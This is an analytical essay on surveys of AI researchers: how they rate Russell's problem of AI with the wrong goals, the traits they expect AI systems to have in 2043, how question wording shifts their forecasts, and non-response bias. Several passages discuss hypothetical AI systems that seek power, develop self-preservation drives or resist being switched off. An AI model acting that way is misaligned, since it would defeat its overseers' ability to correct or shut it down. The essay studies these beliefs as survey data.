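Respondents rated how important the problem is, how hard it is compared with other problems in AI, and how valuable it is to work on it "today." The 2016 column uses the round fractions from AI Impacts' summary of that year's survey.

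| Share of respondents who called the problem | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | two thirds | 82% | 86% |
| Very important or among the most important in the field | – | 58% | 54% |
| Among the most important in the field | – | 21% | 13% |
| Harder or much harder than other problems | – | 57% | 57% |
| At least as valuable to work on today as other problems | one third | 60% | 70% |
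| More or much more valuable to work on today | – | 27% | 31% |

Respondents' ratings of the value of working on the problem changed the most. In 2016, about two thirds considered it less valuable than other work in AI, but by 2023 only 30 percent did. Grace and colleagues report that ratings of the problem's importance and difficulty also rose after 2016.

Between 2022 and 2023, opinion moved toward the middle. The share of respondents who called the problem unimportant or not real fell from 18 to 14 percent, and the share who put it among the most important in the field fell from 21 to 13 percent. The second drop is larger than its margin of error of about 5 points, if about as many people answered this question in 2022 as answered the survey's general question on safety research (263). The 4-point drop in the combined share for the top two answers could be chance.

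A respondent can consistently call a problem important and hard but no more valuable to work on now than other problems. Someone who expects HLMI in 2047 may think the work can wait until researchers know what advanced systems look like. A year's work on a very hard problem may also achieve little. And because the importance question involves no comparison, a respondent can call most problems in the field very important, while the value question requires a choice between them.

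Respondents were more supportive of safety research in general. In 2023, 70 percent thought society should give it higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, including policy research and making algorithms easier for people to understand, so respondents who support it don't necessarily support work on Russell's problem. The two questions also involve different comparisons, so a researcher can think that safety gets too little attention and still think that one more person working on it would achieve about as much as one more person working on anything else.

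The importance ratings are weaker evidence for the fifth premise than they appear, because respondents judged whether the argument "points at an important problem," which they could grant without accepting every step. A researcher who worries about hiring software that optimizes the wrong measure might answer "very important" and still find it absurd that the software would resist being switched off. The ratings also don't show how likely respondents think a disaster is, and even a 2 percent chance is enough to make a problem very important.

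### The traits of AI systems in 2043

A question new in 2023 separates Russell's two points better. Between 649 and 667 respondents rated how likely it is that at least some state-of-the-art AI systems in 2043 will have each of eleven traits. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues give the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely" for the three most expected traits:

- finding unexpected ways to achieve goals (82 percent)
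- being able to talk like a human expert on most topics (81 percent)
- frequently behaving in ways that surprise people (69 percent)

"Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below "even chance," a band that starts at 40 percent. This is striking because a single advanced system that seeks power would be enough to meet the question's condition.

Respondents therefore largely accepted something close to Russell's first point, since a system that finds unexpected ways to reach its goal is likely to do things its designers would have ruled out if they had thought of them. They were more doubtful about his second point. But respondents who gave power-seeking in 2043 a low rating were not necessarily rejecting that point, which is about "sufficiently capable" systems. In the combined forecast, the chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, four years later, so some respondents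 may have thought systems in 2043 would not be capable enough. Others may have expected developers to train the tendency out.

The word "power" could also have lowered the ratings. A program that rents extra servers to finish a job on time is acquiring computing resources, as Russell describes, but few people would call that an action to attain power.

Respondents were divided on all eleven of these traits. No more than 55 percent rated any one of them "very likely," and no more than 55 percent rated any one "very unlikely."

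### Concern about AI with the wrong goals

In the same survey, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. Two are about wrong goals. In one, a powerful AI system whose goals are "not set right" causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions. These two scenarios ranked seventh and tenth by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern."

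| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI manipulates large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

These are the five highest results. Only six of the eleven scenarios reached 50 percent, so at most one of the two about wrong goals did. All eleven were above 30 percent.

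In at least three of the top five concerns, the harm comes from people who use AI for their own ends. A terrorist who designs a virus with AI needs a system that does what he wants, which is nearly the opposite of Russell's problem. Respondents therefore had serious worries about AI that do not depend on the fifth premise.

Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can deserve concern because it is probable, disastrous, or both. The ranking therefore doesn't show that respondents thought wrong goals were unlikely, or that they thought them harmless. False information was already spreading in 2023, so its probability was close to 100 percent. A respondent might give a catastrophe from wrong goals a 5 percent chance, consider it a thousand times worse than false information, and still choose "a little concern" because it seems remote.

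### Concerns blamed on misunderstandings

Fifty-five percent of respondents blamed concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of AI research, which may seem to contradict the importance ratings. The figure was 59 percent in 2022. In both years, 17 percent answered "not much" or "hardly at all."

But the question doesn't specify which concerns it means, so a respondent who thought of newspaper stories about conscious robots could attribute those concerns to misunderstandings and still fully agree with Russell's passage.

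In 2016, 74 respondents described the misunderstandings they thought most important, and AI Impacts sorted their answers into categories, some of which overlap. The most common answer, given by 13 respondents, was that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress. Ten said people overestimate the state of the art in other ways. Many of these complaints were about timing and may be less accurate now, since researchers brought their own HLMI forecast forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

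Some respondents rejected parts of the argument for danger. Eleven rejected the idea that AI will control people or come into conflict with them, and five rejected the idea that AI will go outside its programming. Only five rejected the expectation of sudden or surprising events, the category closest to an intelligence explosion. With so few answers, the order of the categories is more informative than the exact counts.

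### Self-preservation and the off switch

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller survey, is the closest published source of evidence on whether researchers who accept one premise also accept others. Field had 111 AI experts rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. He mainly contacted NeurIPS authors, but also invited PhD students, personal contacts and AI safety researchers from a fellowship program. About 10 percent of the people he emailed responded.

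| Statement | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

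Half of these experts agreed with a statement similar to Russell's second point. The statement has no date and applies only to "sufficiently advanced" AI, which may explain why their agreement seems at odds with the low ratings for power-seeking in 2043. This supports the idea that some ESPAI respondents doubted the date more than the principle.

The three groups differed little on whether such drives will emerge, but far more on whether people could simply switch the system off. Safety researchers almost unanimously rejected that idea, while academics and industry researchers gave average answers near the middle of the scale. The main disagreement may therefore be about control, although only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers.

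Field found two clusters of answers. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think it will have no goals of its own, that an off switch will be enough and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect self-preservation and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. This is evidence that views on the fifth and sixth premises go together. The links may be fairly loose, since a correlation of 0.25 was enough for a link to appear in his chart, and at that strength one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. None of the nine statements is about an intelligence explosion, so the clusters can't show whether people who expect one also expect AI to be uncontrollable.

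Many experts didn't know the term "instrumental convergence," the technical name for Russell's second point. According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of it, but in the results, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63 percent had at most heard of it. Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. It is also plausible that concern leads to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

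In his experiment, each participant read one of four texts, including an excerpt from the same essay by Russell that AI Impacts used. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the four clearly changed their beliefs. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

### Why answers from different people cannot be multiplied

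Multiplying the typical answers to separate questions can be misleading. Suppose a survey asks for the chance of an intelligence explosion and the chance that AI then escapes human control. On both questions, half of the researchers answer 80 percent and half answer 10 percent. The median and mean are 45 percent for each question, and multiplying the two results gives about 20 percent.

The correct figure depends on who gave which answers:

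| | First half of researchers | Second half of researchers | Average chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people are worried on both questions | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 32.5% |
| Different people are worried on each question | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 8% |

In the first case, researchers are split between those who expect disaster and those who dismiss it. In the second, they all think disaster is unlikely, but for opposite reasons. If different people answer the two questions, both cases produce the same survey results, and the 20 percent figure is wrong in both.

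ESPAI presents a further obstacle to multiplying the probabilities because it has none for the fifth premise. Respondents rated the importance of Russell's problem in words, and the power-seeking question is about whether at least one such system will exist in 2043, not what AI would do after an explosion.

### Why a 5 percent chance of catastrophe does not imply an explosion

The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes of HLMI a 5 percent chance. Any such estimate is the sum of two parts:

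P(catastrophe) = P(explosion) × P(catastrophe, given explosion) + P(no explosion) × P(catastrophe, given no explosion)

Very different beliefs can produce the same total:

| Chance of an explosion | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first of these four researchers thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible, while the fourth is nearly certain one will happen but doesn't think it makes catastrophe any more likely.

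A 5 percent answer does limit how dangerous a person can think an explosion would be. The speed-up question and the impact question both assume HLMI, so one person's answers to them can be combined. Someone who held both medians, with an 80 percent chance of a tenfold speed-up within thirty years and a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, could give such an outcome at most

0.05 / 0.80 ≈ 6%

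if the speed-up happens. She would expect dramatic acceleration and think that it would very probably not end in disaster. How many respondents think this way is unknown.

### The missing cross-tabulation

The 2023 data could answer part of this question, because nearly all of the 299 people who rated the explosion argument also estimated the long-run impact of HLMI. The dataset from AI Impacts would show whether people who find the argument likely also give catastrophe a higher chance, but nobody appears to have published that comparison. Grace and colleagues break down the catastrophe estimates by seniority, region, sector and how much respondents had thought about the subject, but not by their views on an explosion.

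For 2016, AI Impacts published correlations only between answers to the three explosion questions, which cover the premises about speed and not those about goals or catastrophe. A high correlation between two answers would also not mean that respondents accept both claims. If some respondents gave a speed-up a 10 percent chance and superintelligence 5 percent, and the rest gave them 20 and 10 percent, the correlation would be perfect even though nobody thought either was likely.

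A cross-tabulation of the 2023 answers would detect only a fairly large difference between respondents who rated the argument below "about even" (about 140) and those who rated it above (about 87). If about 38 percent of each group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, as in the whole sample, the margin of error for the difference would be about 13 points. Adding the 2022 answers would reduce it to about 9.

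Including Russell's problem would be harder. About 48 percent of the 2023 respondents rated its importance, so if AI Impacts assigned those questions independently of the explosion questions, only about 140 people rated both the problem and the explosion argument. That sample is large enough to detect a strong link between the two, but too small to estimate how many researchers accept every step of the argument from fast progress to catastrophe.

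## How question wording changes the forecasts

In 2023, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at all work by 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on the question's wording. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the gaps can't come from asking different kinds of people. The gaps limit how much readers can rely on any single date. Wording may also have affected the answers on an intelligence explosion, but AI Impacts worded each of those questions only one way, so the survey can't show whether it did.

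### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent who dated HLMI gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues first discarded unusable answers, including 555 in which the chance of having reached a milestone fell as time passed, which is impossible. They then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero and climbs toward 100 percent:

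F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) × ∫ *u*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*u*) d*u*, from *u* = 0 to *u* = *t*/θ

F(*t*) is the chance of HLMI within *t* years. The number *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over more or fewer years, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100 percent.

Take a researcher whose answers match the 2023 medians. She gives HLMI a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. The fitting procedure looks for the *k* and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

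(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)²

The best fit is at about *k* = 1.6 and θ = 15.5 years. Her curve gives 9.4, 50.3 and 89.5 percent at the three points, each within one percentage point of her answer. It also gives probabilities she never stated, such as 24 percent within 10 years and 59 percent by 2047.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly, but usually not three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data and found that some fitted curves seriously distort respondents' answers. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98 percent. This happens because the fit minimizes the sum of squared errors, which counts an error of a few points near 99 percent the same as one near 50, although the error near 99 changes the odds far more. When Adamczewski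 tried curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly moved. The choice of curve therefore matters little for the published dates, but more for studies of individual respondents.

### Averaging the curves

Grace and colleagues combine the forecasts by averaging all respondents' probabilities for each future year. The date they publish for an even chance is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent.

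Suppose the researcher above has two colleagues. One is practically certain that HLMI will arrive within 15 years, and the other thinks it never will. For 2047 their average is

(59 + 100 + 0) / 3 = 53

percent. The combined curve can't rise above 67 percent, however long one waits, because the third researcher always contributes zero. People with very late dates have a similar effect in the real data. By Adamczewski's calculation, the averaged forecast for full automation of labor doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843.

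Averaging the years instead would be much worse. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. The median answer for a 90 percent chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years, which is what four such entries among 875 respondents would produce.

Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability for each year, which lowers the combined forecast's probability of very early or very late dates, but he has little confidence that this is an improvement. He is much surer that a summary should show how much respondents disagree, because readers can mistake a narrow confidence band around an average for consensus, when it only shows how precisely the survey measured that average.

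### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group received probabilities of HLMI arriving and filled in the years, while the fixed-years group received years and filled in the probabilities. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years in the first group and within 34 years in the second. A person with a settled forecast would give consistent answers to both versions of the question.

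The same difference appears in the raw answers, before any curves are fitted. Respondents asked for a number of years typically gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, while those asked for a probability typically gave it a 30 percent chance over the same period.

The effect appeared in more than one wave and on more than one question. In 2016, AI Impacts found that asking about fixed years produced later forecasts for HLMI and for most tasks and occupations, as it had in earlier tests on workers from an online marketplace. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found, in a regression that controlled for region, seniority and citations, that the fixed-probabilities wording brought the date of HLMI forward by about 29 percent. That estimate was only just statistically significant, but the far larger 2023 survey leaves little doubt about the direction.

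One possible cause is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90 percent suggests that such a year exists. Respondents could write "never," but few did. When the question gives the years and asks for probabilities, zero is an easy answer. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years might also take them as the reasonable range and spread their probabilities across it.

Nobody knows which format gives more accurate dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that earlier forecasting research had documented the difference without settling this question. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares the two formats in simulations and among 1,147 people who completed five surveys. In the simulations, fixed-probabilities questions could recover each forecaster's skill. That helps identify good forecasters, but a format that ranks people reliably can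 still make all their dates too early or too late.

Grace and colleagues give the two versions equal weight, which is reasonable when there is no known reason to prefer one. The 2047 date therefore depends on an even split between two incompatible sets of answers. Using only one version would have produced a headline date of 2040 or 2057. The 17-year gap between those dates is larger than the 13-year drop in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023.

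Both waves used both versions of the question, so the drop can be checked with the wording held constant. In the fixed-probabilities group, the average time to an even chance of HLMI, excluding the most extreme answers, still fell by 12.5 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4. This comparison can show a change even if the wording biases the answers, provided the bias stays about the same.

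### Tasks and occupations

The second contrast is larger. Some respondents dated HLMI, which is about tasks, and others dated full automation of labor (FAOL), which is about occupations. These are the combined forecasts from the three waves:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
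| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap at 50% | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

The gap is much smaller at 10 percent than at 50 percent, but always in the same direction. The dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) are also less stable. They moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. This is partly because fewer people answered the question (97, 202 and 774 in the three waves) and partly because the average probability rises slowly over time, so a small change in the answers can greatly shift the year it reaches 50 percent.

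The median answers from 2023 show the contrast before any fitting or averaging:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years to a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years to a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years to a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

In 2016, the 20-year answers were even further apart, at 10 percent for HLMI and 0.01 percent for FAOL, a factor of a thousand.

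These forecasts, like the late date for automating AI researchers, are hard to reconcile with the definitions. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL shouldn't come later than HLMI. It could come earlier, because some tasks belong to no occupation.

The objection that an occupation is more than a bundle of tasks might justify a short delay between automating every task and automating every occupation, but hardly one of seven decades. A nurse, for example, has to notice which of twenty jobs on a ward is most urgent, and a list of the twenty might leave that out. But deciding what to do next is also something human workers do, so "every task" ought to include it.

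### What might explain the gap

The questions differ in more than their use of "task" and "occupation." Respondents were told to assume that human science continues without major negative disruption only when they were asked about HLMI, so anyone who feared a war or an economic collapse had reason to give FAOL a later date.

The size of this effect has a limit. Suppose that someone holds both of the median answers for 20 years, 30 percent for HLMI if science is undisrupted and 2 percent for FAOL with no such assumption. Since HLMI would bring FAOL with it, her chance of undisrupted science can be at most

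0.02 / 0.30 ≈ 7%

For the assumption to explain the gap, a researcher would have to put the chance of a major disruption to science within 20 years at 93 percent or more. Few researchers can have been that pessimistic, so the assumption explains only a small part of the gap.

The preceding questions are a more likely explanation for the gap. Respondents were asked about FAOL only after estimating when four particular jobs would be automated, and then when an occupation they expected to be among the last would be, so they had just been thinking about a very hard job. Respondents asked about HLMI had not answered these questions first.

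The 2016 answers fit this explanation. The median forecast for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years for an occupation expected to be among the last automated, and 90 years for full automation. Taken literally, these answers are also contradictory, because full automation can't happen before that occupation is automated. The answers make sense if respondents roughly repeated the number they had just given for a very hard job.

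Grace and colleagues suggest two further possibilities, based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may think of occupations as including physical work but forget about it when they read "task." They may also give the year when they expect employers to actually replace workers, although both definitions are about feasibility. Either mistake would make their FAOL forecasts later. The FAOL and HLMI questions differed in all these ways at once, so the surveys can't show how much each difference contributed. Surveys that changed one feature at a time could, for example by asking about single jobs before HLMI as well.

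AI Impacts tried a third approach, which doesn't ask for a date. Respondents stated how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covered 20 percent of the distance in 5 years, it would need 20 more years at the same pace. The economist Robin Hanson, who devised this method, had found that it gave much later dates than direct questions. In 2023, however, the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years of the combined HLMI forecast and far below the 93 years for FAOL. This gives the earlier date only limited support, because each projection is for a single area, and machines could reach human level in most areas of AI research long before they can do every task.

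Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. His combined forecast, which uses medians, gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Pooling hides a disagreement that readers ought to know about, but he does it because publishing two dates lets people pick one. He found seven papers that cited either date from the 2023 survey, and six of them gave only the HLMI date. People who read that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 have usually not learned that the FAOL wording gave 2116 in the same survey.

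### Example odds and very small probabilities

Wording can move estimates of rare disasters much further than it moves dates. The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median 2 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known odds, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn's chance of becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median for extinction from AI was now 1 in 30 million, which is lower by a factor of

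0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

or nearly six orders of magnitude.

The follow-up introduced the examples and the new format at the same time, so it can't show which had the larger effect. Both could plausibly matter. People asked for a percentage tend to give whole numbers, and someone who believes the odds are 1 in 30 million would have to type 0.0000033. The examples may have suggested that a sensible answer has many zeros. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, since an unusual list of examples can bias answers downward just as a percentage box can bias them upward.

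Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) explain in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. They planned to test whether good forecasters do better when they compare a risk with a familiar one, such as lightning.

Grace and colleagues accept that their own respondents might be subject to a similar effect, but give two reasons to expect a smaller one. First, AI researchers know the subject and have quantitative training. Second, respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave extremely bad outcomes a higher chance, although one might expect practice to lower their estimates.

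The first reason is sensible. The second is weak, and Grace and colleagues note in an appendix that people may think a lot about the subject because they are already worried. The figures behind it also conflict. In one table, 71 percent of respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. In another, the median is 5 percent both for those who had thought more and for those who had thought less. If the tables use the same groups, they can't both be right, because a group in which 71 percent answer above 10 percent must have a median above 10 percent. On the extinction question, the medians were 9 and 5 percent, a much smaller difference.

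Example odds would probably affect AI researchers' answers far less than the public's, but even a smaller effect could matter. If they lowered researchers' answers by a factor of only 100, a median of 5 percent would become 0.05 percent. ESPAI is well suited to testing this because it already assigns different versions of the extinction question at random. Two of those versions have produced inconsistent answers even without example odds.

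### The unmeasured effect on the explosion questions

AI Impacts used two question formats for the dates of tasks, occupations and HLMI, but only one for the three explosion questions. The size of any framing effect on the explosion answers is therefore unknown. Steady medians across three waves aren't evidence that the effect is small, because the same wording would reproduce the same bias each time.

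The date forecasts suggest which way wording may shift answers to the speed-up and superintelligence questions. Both questions use the fixed-years format, which produced later dates for HLMI. Asking instead how many years after HLMI a tenfold speed-up would have an even chance might well get shorter answers. The curve drawn through the medians earlier put that point at nine and a half years. If the format mattered as much here as it did for HLMI in 2023, the other version would give a little under five. This is a guess by analogy, but if it is right, the typical respondent would go from expecting no sudden explosion to finding one about as likely as not.

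The forecasts could also depend on the starting point, because both questions assume HLMI, which respondents seem to picture as easier to achieve than FAOL. They might expect more to follow from the automation of every job than from machines that can do "every task," even though such machines should already be able to do every job.

The phrase "e.g. by a factor of ten" also doesn't set an exact threshold. Separate versions of the question for threefold, tenfold and hundredfold increases would show whether the number affects people's answers. If the answers barely changed, the 20 and 80 percent medians would reflect a general expectation of acceleration more than a forecast of a tenfold speed-up.

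The argument question also presents a case for an explosion and no case against. This could push the ratings up, because a respondent who has just read about a feedback loop may not think of slow experiments or scarce computer chips unless someone mentions them. The introduction, "Some people have argued the following," could push the ratings down, because it presents the argument as other people's view. The word "could" should raise agreement among respondents who take it literally, as a claim that an explosion is possible.

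The five answer bands can also influence the answers. They have equal widths, so the middle one is "about even chance," and a respondent with no clear opinion may choose it because it is in the middle. With bands of 0–1, 1–5, 5–20, 20–50 and 50–100 percent, the middle one would cover 5 to 20 percent, and the median answer would probably be lower. The actual bands also hide very low estimates, because someone who thinks the argument has a one-in-a-million chance of being right gives the same answer as someone who thinks it has a 20 percent chance.

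Some changes of wording make little difference. In 2023, half of the respondents asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research saw an extra example, about bias in AI systems. Their answers differed only slightly from the other half's, well within what chance would produce (*p* = 0.56). People may have firmer views on whether a field deserves more support than on what would happen after an event nobody has seen.

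Studies of how people respond to arguments about AI risk give mixed guidance on how much the missing counterargument matters. In Field's experiment, none of the four texts clearly changed readers' beliefs, and the tournament's participants were nearly as divided after their long debate as before it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up that brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI to find out why they disagreed. These studies all concern beliefs about danger, which people may hold for many reasons, so a respondent's rating of one short argument they have just read could be much easier to change.

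AI Impacts could easily test the effect of wording directly by showing some respondents the argument as it stands, some the argument followed by the best short reply, and some only the claim that progress will become ten times faster within five years. The test would need a large sample, however. If the 299 people who rated the argument in 2023 had been split between two versions, the margin of error for the difference would have been about 11 points, so only a large effect would have been detectable. With all 2,778 respondents, the margin would have been under 4 points.

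## Who answered, and how their forecasts have fared

Careful wording doesn't prevent bias if the people who answer a survey think differently from those who ignore it. About 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023, some 15,700 people, did not respond. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, and Grace and colleagues name two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and considers AI a threat to humanity's survival. Researchers who share this concern may have been more likely to take the survey than those who find it silly.

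Even a fairly small difference between the two groups could change the headline results. Among respondents, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI at least a 5 percent chance. The median for everyone AI Impacts reached would fall below 5 percent if the same share among non-respondents were lower than

(0.50 − 0.15 × 0.58) / 0.85 ≈ 0.49

or 49 percent. The median rating of the explosion argument is less secure still. It would drop from "about even" to "unlikely" if 51 percent of non-respondents rated the argument below even, compared with 47 percent of respondents. Differences this small would leave the wide spread of opinion intact, but the exact medians depend on who answered.

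### Checks for bias

AI Impacts tried to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. In a pilot, AI Impacts offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Comparing the two groups' answers would be a useful further test, because money should attract people who care less about the topic. If the group offered money was less worried about AI, people who didn't respond even when offered $50 may be less worried still.

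About 95 percent of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. In its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least concerned 5 percent dropped out and the next least concerned 5 percent skipped the extinction question. It calculates that the median answer to that question would still be 5 percent.

This worst case leaves out the 492 people, about 15 percent of those who opened the survey, who answered nothing. They could see up to three pages, the third of which mentions human extinction. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, including them would lower the share at or above 5 percent from 58 to 49 percent, and the median would fall just below 5 percent. Most of them probably left for reasons unrelated to the subject, but the result is less secure than the FAQ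 suggests.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely. These differences distort the results only if the groups also hold different opinions. Industry and academic researchers gave extremely bad outcomes the same median probability, 5 percent. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field.

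This kind of comparison covers only traits that are publicly recorded, such as age, country and citation count. It can't show whether researchers who think AI might cause extinction are more or less likely than others to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about it. Of the twelve people who explained why they declined the 2024 survey, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as calls to slow AI down. Twelve people are far too few to show how common this motive is.

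AI Impacts' best reply is that the median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 percent among respondents who had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought. For these respondents, the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, so activists didn't produce that figure. The sample could still be skewed, because researchers who dismiss the whole subject may have skipped the survey and so be missing from this group too.

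The FAQ also defends the response rate as normal. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26 percent and an expected rate of about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. It also cites a similar recent survey of AI researchers that got 4 percent. The survey's own rate of 15 percent is good by that standard. But a normal response rate doesn't rule out bias, because the other surveys may be biased too. AI Impacts accepts that some bias probably remains and suggests paying a few people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

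### Objections to the sponsors and the sample

Some prominent researchers objected to the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that runs the AAAI conference, read the questions and declined to take part because many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." A vague invitation cannot prevent this kind of non-response. He also objected that some questions require respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. The speed-up, superintelligence and impact questions do require that assumption, but the three on extinction do not.

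Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because it asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The criticism is fair, because a policymaker can't tell from the numbers which danger to prepare for.

Grace replied to Scientific American that researchers' views on existential risk deserve at least one survey. She answered the charge of bias by pointing out that she had written at length on the arguments *against* expecting AI to wipe out humanity. In her FAQ, she adds that funding for such work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents. She argues that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing non-response bias while trying to create it.

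This is a good answer to the suspicion that AI Impacts deliberately slanted the results. Sponsors and organizers can still influence a survey through their choice of subject. In 2023, nearly all respondents got an extinction question and the question on HLMI's long-run impact, while only about half rated the eleven scenarios, which include misinformation and inequality. That choice affects which findings newspapers report, though it doesn't make any of the answers wrong.

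Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the choice of venues for leaving out the two main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Researchers who publish there might well worry more about present harms and less about extinction. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she rarely does extra work for strangers, and she suspected that respondents were disproportionately junior people with less email to answer.

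### Seniority, region and prior thought

Mitchell was right that senior people responded less often. Their opinions, however, were mostly similar to everyone else's:

| Respondents in 2023 | Gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| In current field 5+ years | 54.4% |
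| In current field 10+ years | 51.4% |
| In current field 20+ years | 48.0% |

Concern falls steadily with time in the field but varies little with citations, although Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. Among people with at least 20 years' experience, the median answer was below the widely quoted 5 percent. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on the forecast date of HLMI, but each of the groups compared had only 36 to 65 people, so only a large difference would have been detectable.

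Region mattered more. Respondents who studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and in all three waves they expected it significantly sooner than those from North America. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent, against 5 percent for North Americans and Europeans. Since people in Asia were also less likely to respond, correcting for region would make the forecasts slightly earlier and more pessimistic, the opposite of what the critics suspect. On the impact question, though, the Asian median for "extremely bad" matched the others' at 5 percent, and the median for "extremely good" was higher, at 15 percent against 10.

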